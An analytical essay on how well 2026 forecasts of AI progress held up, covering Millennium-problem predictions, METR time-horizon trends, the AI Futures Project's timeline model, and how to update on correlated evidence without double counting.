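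Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that someone would solve an additional Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The question said "additional" because of the Navier–Stokes result, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) had reported on September 8. This forecast is nearly the same as the 2035 forecast, though it may look much less wrong. If the superforecasters answered three months before the deadline and gave each of the five remaining problems the same constant chance of being solved, a 10% chance of at least one solution implies about 2.1% per problem per quarter. At that rate, the median date for a given problem is about eight years away, near the end of 2034.

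Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The human forecasters' rate of 2.1% a quarter comes to about 0.9% in 40 days, which is above Claude's 0.5% limit. Claude later concluded that its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about such a feat when it may already have happened.

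Other forecasts used looser or stricter conditions. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had earlier asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave a 60% probability for 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) asked whether AI would solve the next problem to fall, rather than by what date. Another Metaculus question (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

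| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will anyone settle the Riemann hypothesis? | 2035, in November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Will anyone solve an additional Millennium problem by the end of 2026? | 10%, in autumn 2026 | Yes |
| Will AI solve the next Millennium problem? | 38%, in November 2025 | Yes, Navier–Stokes |
| Will AI solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040? | 60%, in 2025 | Yes, 14 years early |
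| When will an independent AI solve one and a journal publish it? | December 2035, in mid-2026 | Still open |

The Riemann proof does not settle the last question, because Alpöge guided the work and no journal has published it. Only 17 people had answered that question, and their combined forecast gave a 25% chance of a date before 2030. The experts' median forecast of 60% for 2040 is hard to fault as a yes-or-no forecast. It equals about 6% a year if the rate is constant, so they probably did not expect success within a year, but that median alone is not enough to confirm this.

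### METR's trend lines and the horizons of November 2026

METR's forecasts are easier to check because they are numerical. In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. Twenty months later, Kinniment and colleagues reported a time horizon of 27 hours. METR initially put the headline trend at one doubling every seven months, but noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one every three to five months.

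| Doubling time assumed in March 2025 | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
| 5 months | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 3 months | 102 hours |

The forecast from the headline seven-month trend was too low by a factor of almost four. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but the forecast would still be too low even if the new tasks had doubled the measured horizon. The faster range contains the outcome, but it is very wide, and METR based it on only six models.

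In a later review for METR, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that the slope of the long-run trend and the forecast of a one-month horizon by about 2030 were among its most important results, and that the paper had done well on both. But by then horizons had risen about sixfold in nine months, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced a 2.4-fold rise. If the recent pace continues, models will reach a one-month horizon more than two years before the forecast date.

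Cotra's January 2026 forecast has held up well. She expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she allowed for a possible speed-up. In March, after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, she decided that her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The November figure is closer to her original forecast than this would suggest, although it covers only public models and the year is not quite over.

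Noise in the measurements makes such episodes likely. In March METR also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so at the recent pace it moves a forecast date by only a little over a month.

An early-2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that time horizons had recently been doubling about every 3.5 months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. In November METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the slowdown hasn't appeared yet, though it could still come in 2027. One reader of the post objected that horizons at an 80% success rate already seemed to have returned to their earlier growth rate after a burst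 of faster growth. Whether progress still looks fast can therefore depend on which success rate is used.

### How the AI Futures model turns trends into dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and improve very quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, the median date that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's best-known author, gave for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. He still considered 2027 the single most likely year. His co-authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Many readers took the title as the forecast, but an intelligence explosion in 2029 would not have proved the team wrong.

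The group's forecasts now come mainly from a computer model of AI progress. It starts with a leading company's effective compute (computing power times software efficiency). The authors use METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute a company would need for an *Automated Coder*, an AI so good that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, a skill the authors call *research taste*. Both speed up software progress, which raises effective compute further. Each author enters a range of values for every uncertain quantity, and the program simulates many futures to produce a spread of dates.

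The results depend most on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. Changing this assumption can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose coding is fully automated when the horizon reaches about 14 working years, ten doublings from 27 hours, and the next doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Date |
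|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 23 months | late 2028 |
| the same time | 36 months | late 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | 57 months | mid-to-late 2031 |

In the first row, even infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months, since 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36. A forecaster with a few noisy data points could not easily tell these cases apart. The number of doublings needed is just as debatable, because nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a whole programming staff.

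By August 2026 the authors preferred to base the estimate on the uplift that programmers at AI companies get from AI. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

time to full automation = D × log₂((U_end − 1) ÷ (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift (U_now) of 2, an uplift of 20 when coding is fully automated (U_end), and a doubling time (D) of five months. The formula gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts full automation in the spring of 2028. Requiring an uplift of 30 instead of 20 would delay that date by only three months. The method's disadvantage is that estimates of current uplift rely heavily on what employees say about their own productivity.

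### Why the authors moved to 2027

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI research would speed up before then. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic contradicted that estimate.

METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

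The main forecast is for a *superhuman AI researcher*, meaning roughly AI good enough that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that this would arrive before 2029. On November 10, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

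| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Keeping only the model's simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and is the easiest to misread. It discards the great majority of the model's simulated futures, because few of them contained such a speed-up, and takes the median of the rest. This is the right way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically sound. But the surprise may mean that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining futures are just outliers. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They looked for the cause of their mistake but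 reached no strong conclusions, and warned that they had published in a hurry.

The forecasters also conditioned on a value in the middle of METR's wide range for the total acceleration. At the low end of that range, 1.3, the same 80% share would make the speed-up from AI only 1.24. The forecasters could not check which part of the range was more likely because Anthropic had redacted parts of METR's report.

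Lifland and colleagues name METR's report, published on November 5, as the biggest single influence on the change, which was not prompted by a theorem or a time horizon. Mowshowitz wrote on November 9 that the report had shortened many people's timelines. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on November 20, so it can't have contributed to the change or to the shorter timelines Mowshowitz described.

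### What people changed after the proof

The clearest change was in another mathematical forecast, on P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Within a week of Alpöge's announcement, a prediction market's price for someone settling the problem before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which multiplies the odds by at least 19. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, came out three days after the announcement and gave traders another reason to raise the price.

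Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the jump was an overreaction. He also considers the market's 16% odds of a verified solution within 37 days too high, while its odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 seemed too low to him. This suggests that the traders were reacting to the news more than forming a consistent view of how quickly such problems would be solved.

Some people changed their views about AI in general. Häggström saw the proof as a sign that AI might be able to start improving itself within months. He had already been warning about very short timelines, so the proof strengthened a belief he held for other reasons. Two weeks is too short to tell whether he is right. The next major result, VP ≠ VNP, was another theorem.

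### Why a few surprises cannot score a method

Suppose someone correctly gives each of ten unrelated events a 10% chance. There is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will happen. If people then quote only the forecast for that event, the forecaster will seem to have judged badly, even though all ten probabilities were correct.

The surprises of 2026 were also related. A sudden improvement in AI mathematics made the Navier–Stokes, Riemann and VP ≠ VNP results all more likely. A forecaster who missed that improvement was bound to miss all three, so those misses are closer to one mistake than to three. Similarly, people who extended METR's trend line will mostly be right or wrong together.

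Scoring forecasts properly requires many forecasts on many subjects, and a few Millennium problems are too few to show whether forecasts generally match outcomes or are biased in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

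The failed Riemann forecasts also don't count against solved problems as evidence, because the people who said 2035 were predicting when a theorem would be proved, not what a proof would imply about other abilities. To test whether solved problems help predict performance at ordinary work, forecasters would have to record, each time AI solves a famous problem, what they now expect agents to achieve at such work a year later. Yudkowsky's warning about the Riemann hypothesis comes close to such a forecast, but it gives no date or measurable result.

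### Accurate trends, wrong effects

Forecasts based on time horizons also predicted the measure better than what followed from it. *METR Time Horizons* was almost exactly right about the doubling time. It also included a guess that horizons of about six months would probably be enough for AI companies to double the pace of their research, and it projected such horizons for early 2028 if the pace held. In November 2026, when public models had a horizon of 27 hours, less than a thirtieth of six working months, METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The post did not rule out that a shorter horizon would be enough, and Anthropic has stronger unreleased models. Still, anyone who expected this acceleration only at six-month horizons would have been surprised.

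Naam finds an error in the opposite direction. He calculates that the 80% horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's own data and 114 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios probably exaggerate the gap, for the same reasons as his comparison with METR's chart. But Naam also says the forecasters were "stunningly accurate" in many cases, which is compatible with his criticism if they were accurate about benchmarks.

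Both errors are possible because the effect of a longer horizon depends on how people use the model. The METR author points out that doubling the horizon does not necessarily double the automation. An agent might need human help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so that each failure takes longer to fix. Some work is worth delegating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. To estimate a speed-up from a horizon, researchers would need to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and doing the rest of the task themselves.

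### Combining the two without counting progress twice

A forecaster who multiplies the odds once for the Riemann proof and again for the long horizons will probably count the same progress twice, because both are signs that AI is advancing quickly at work a program can check. One way to avoid this is to treat the shared cause as a separate step.

In another invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will do nearly all the research at some AI company by the end of 2028. The probability of rapid progress on checkable work is 90% if this happens and 45% if it doesn't. The proof is ten times as likely with rapid progress as without it (50% against 5%), and so are the long horizons. Both are linked to the 2028 outcome only through rapid progress.

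| What the forecaster has taken into account | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| The proof | 31% |
| The proof and the horizons, counted correctly | 33% |
| The proof and the horizons, counted as independent | 45% |

The proof alone nearly convinces the forecaster that progress on checkable work is rapid, so the horizons add only two percentage points. If the horizons had come first, the proof would have added the same two points. More theorems and software benchmarks can't raise the probability above 33%, because even certainty that progress on checkable work is rapid gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 ÷ 0.45 = 2.

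Evidence about other work can still move the forecast a long way. The probability of the 2028 forecast would fall from 33% to 24% if agents kept failing at judgement tasks, assuming that such failure has a probability of 0.5 if the forecast is true and 0.8 if it is false. It would rise from 33% to 80% if agents instead repeatedly produced good research on questions that outsiders chose in advance, assuming probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05. The forecaster has to estimate these probabilities given what the proof and the horizons have already shown, to avoid counting that evidence twice.

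Published forecasts need the same care because they already take some evidence into account. AI Futures' date of 2027 already reflects METR's estimate for Anthropic, so someone who starts from that date should not adjust for the estimate again. That estimate rests partly on benchmark scores, which overlap with the horizons. The Riemann proof came ten days later, and the forecast does not account for it. But AI Futures had already assumed very rapid progress on checkable work, so the proof should move its date only slightly.
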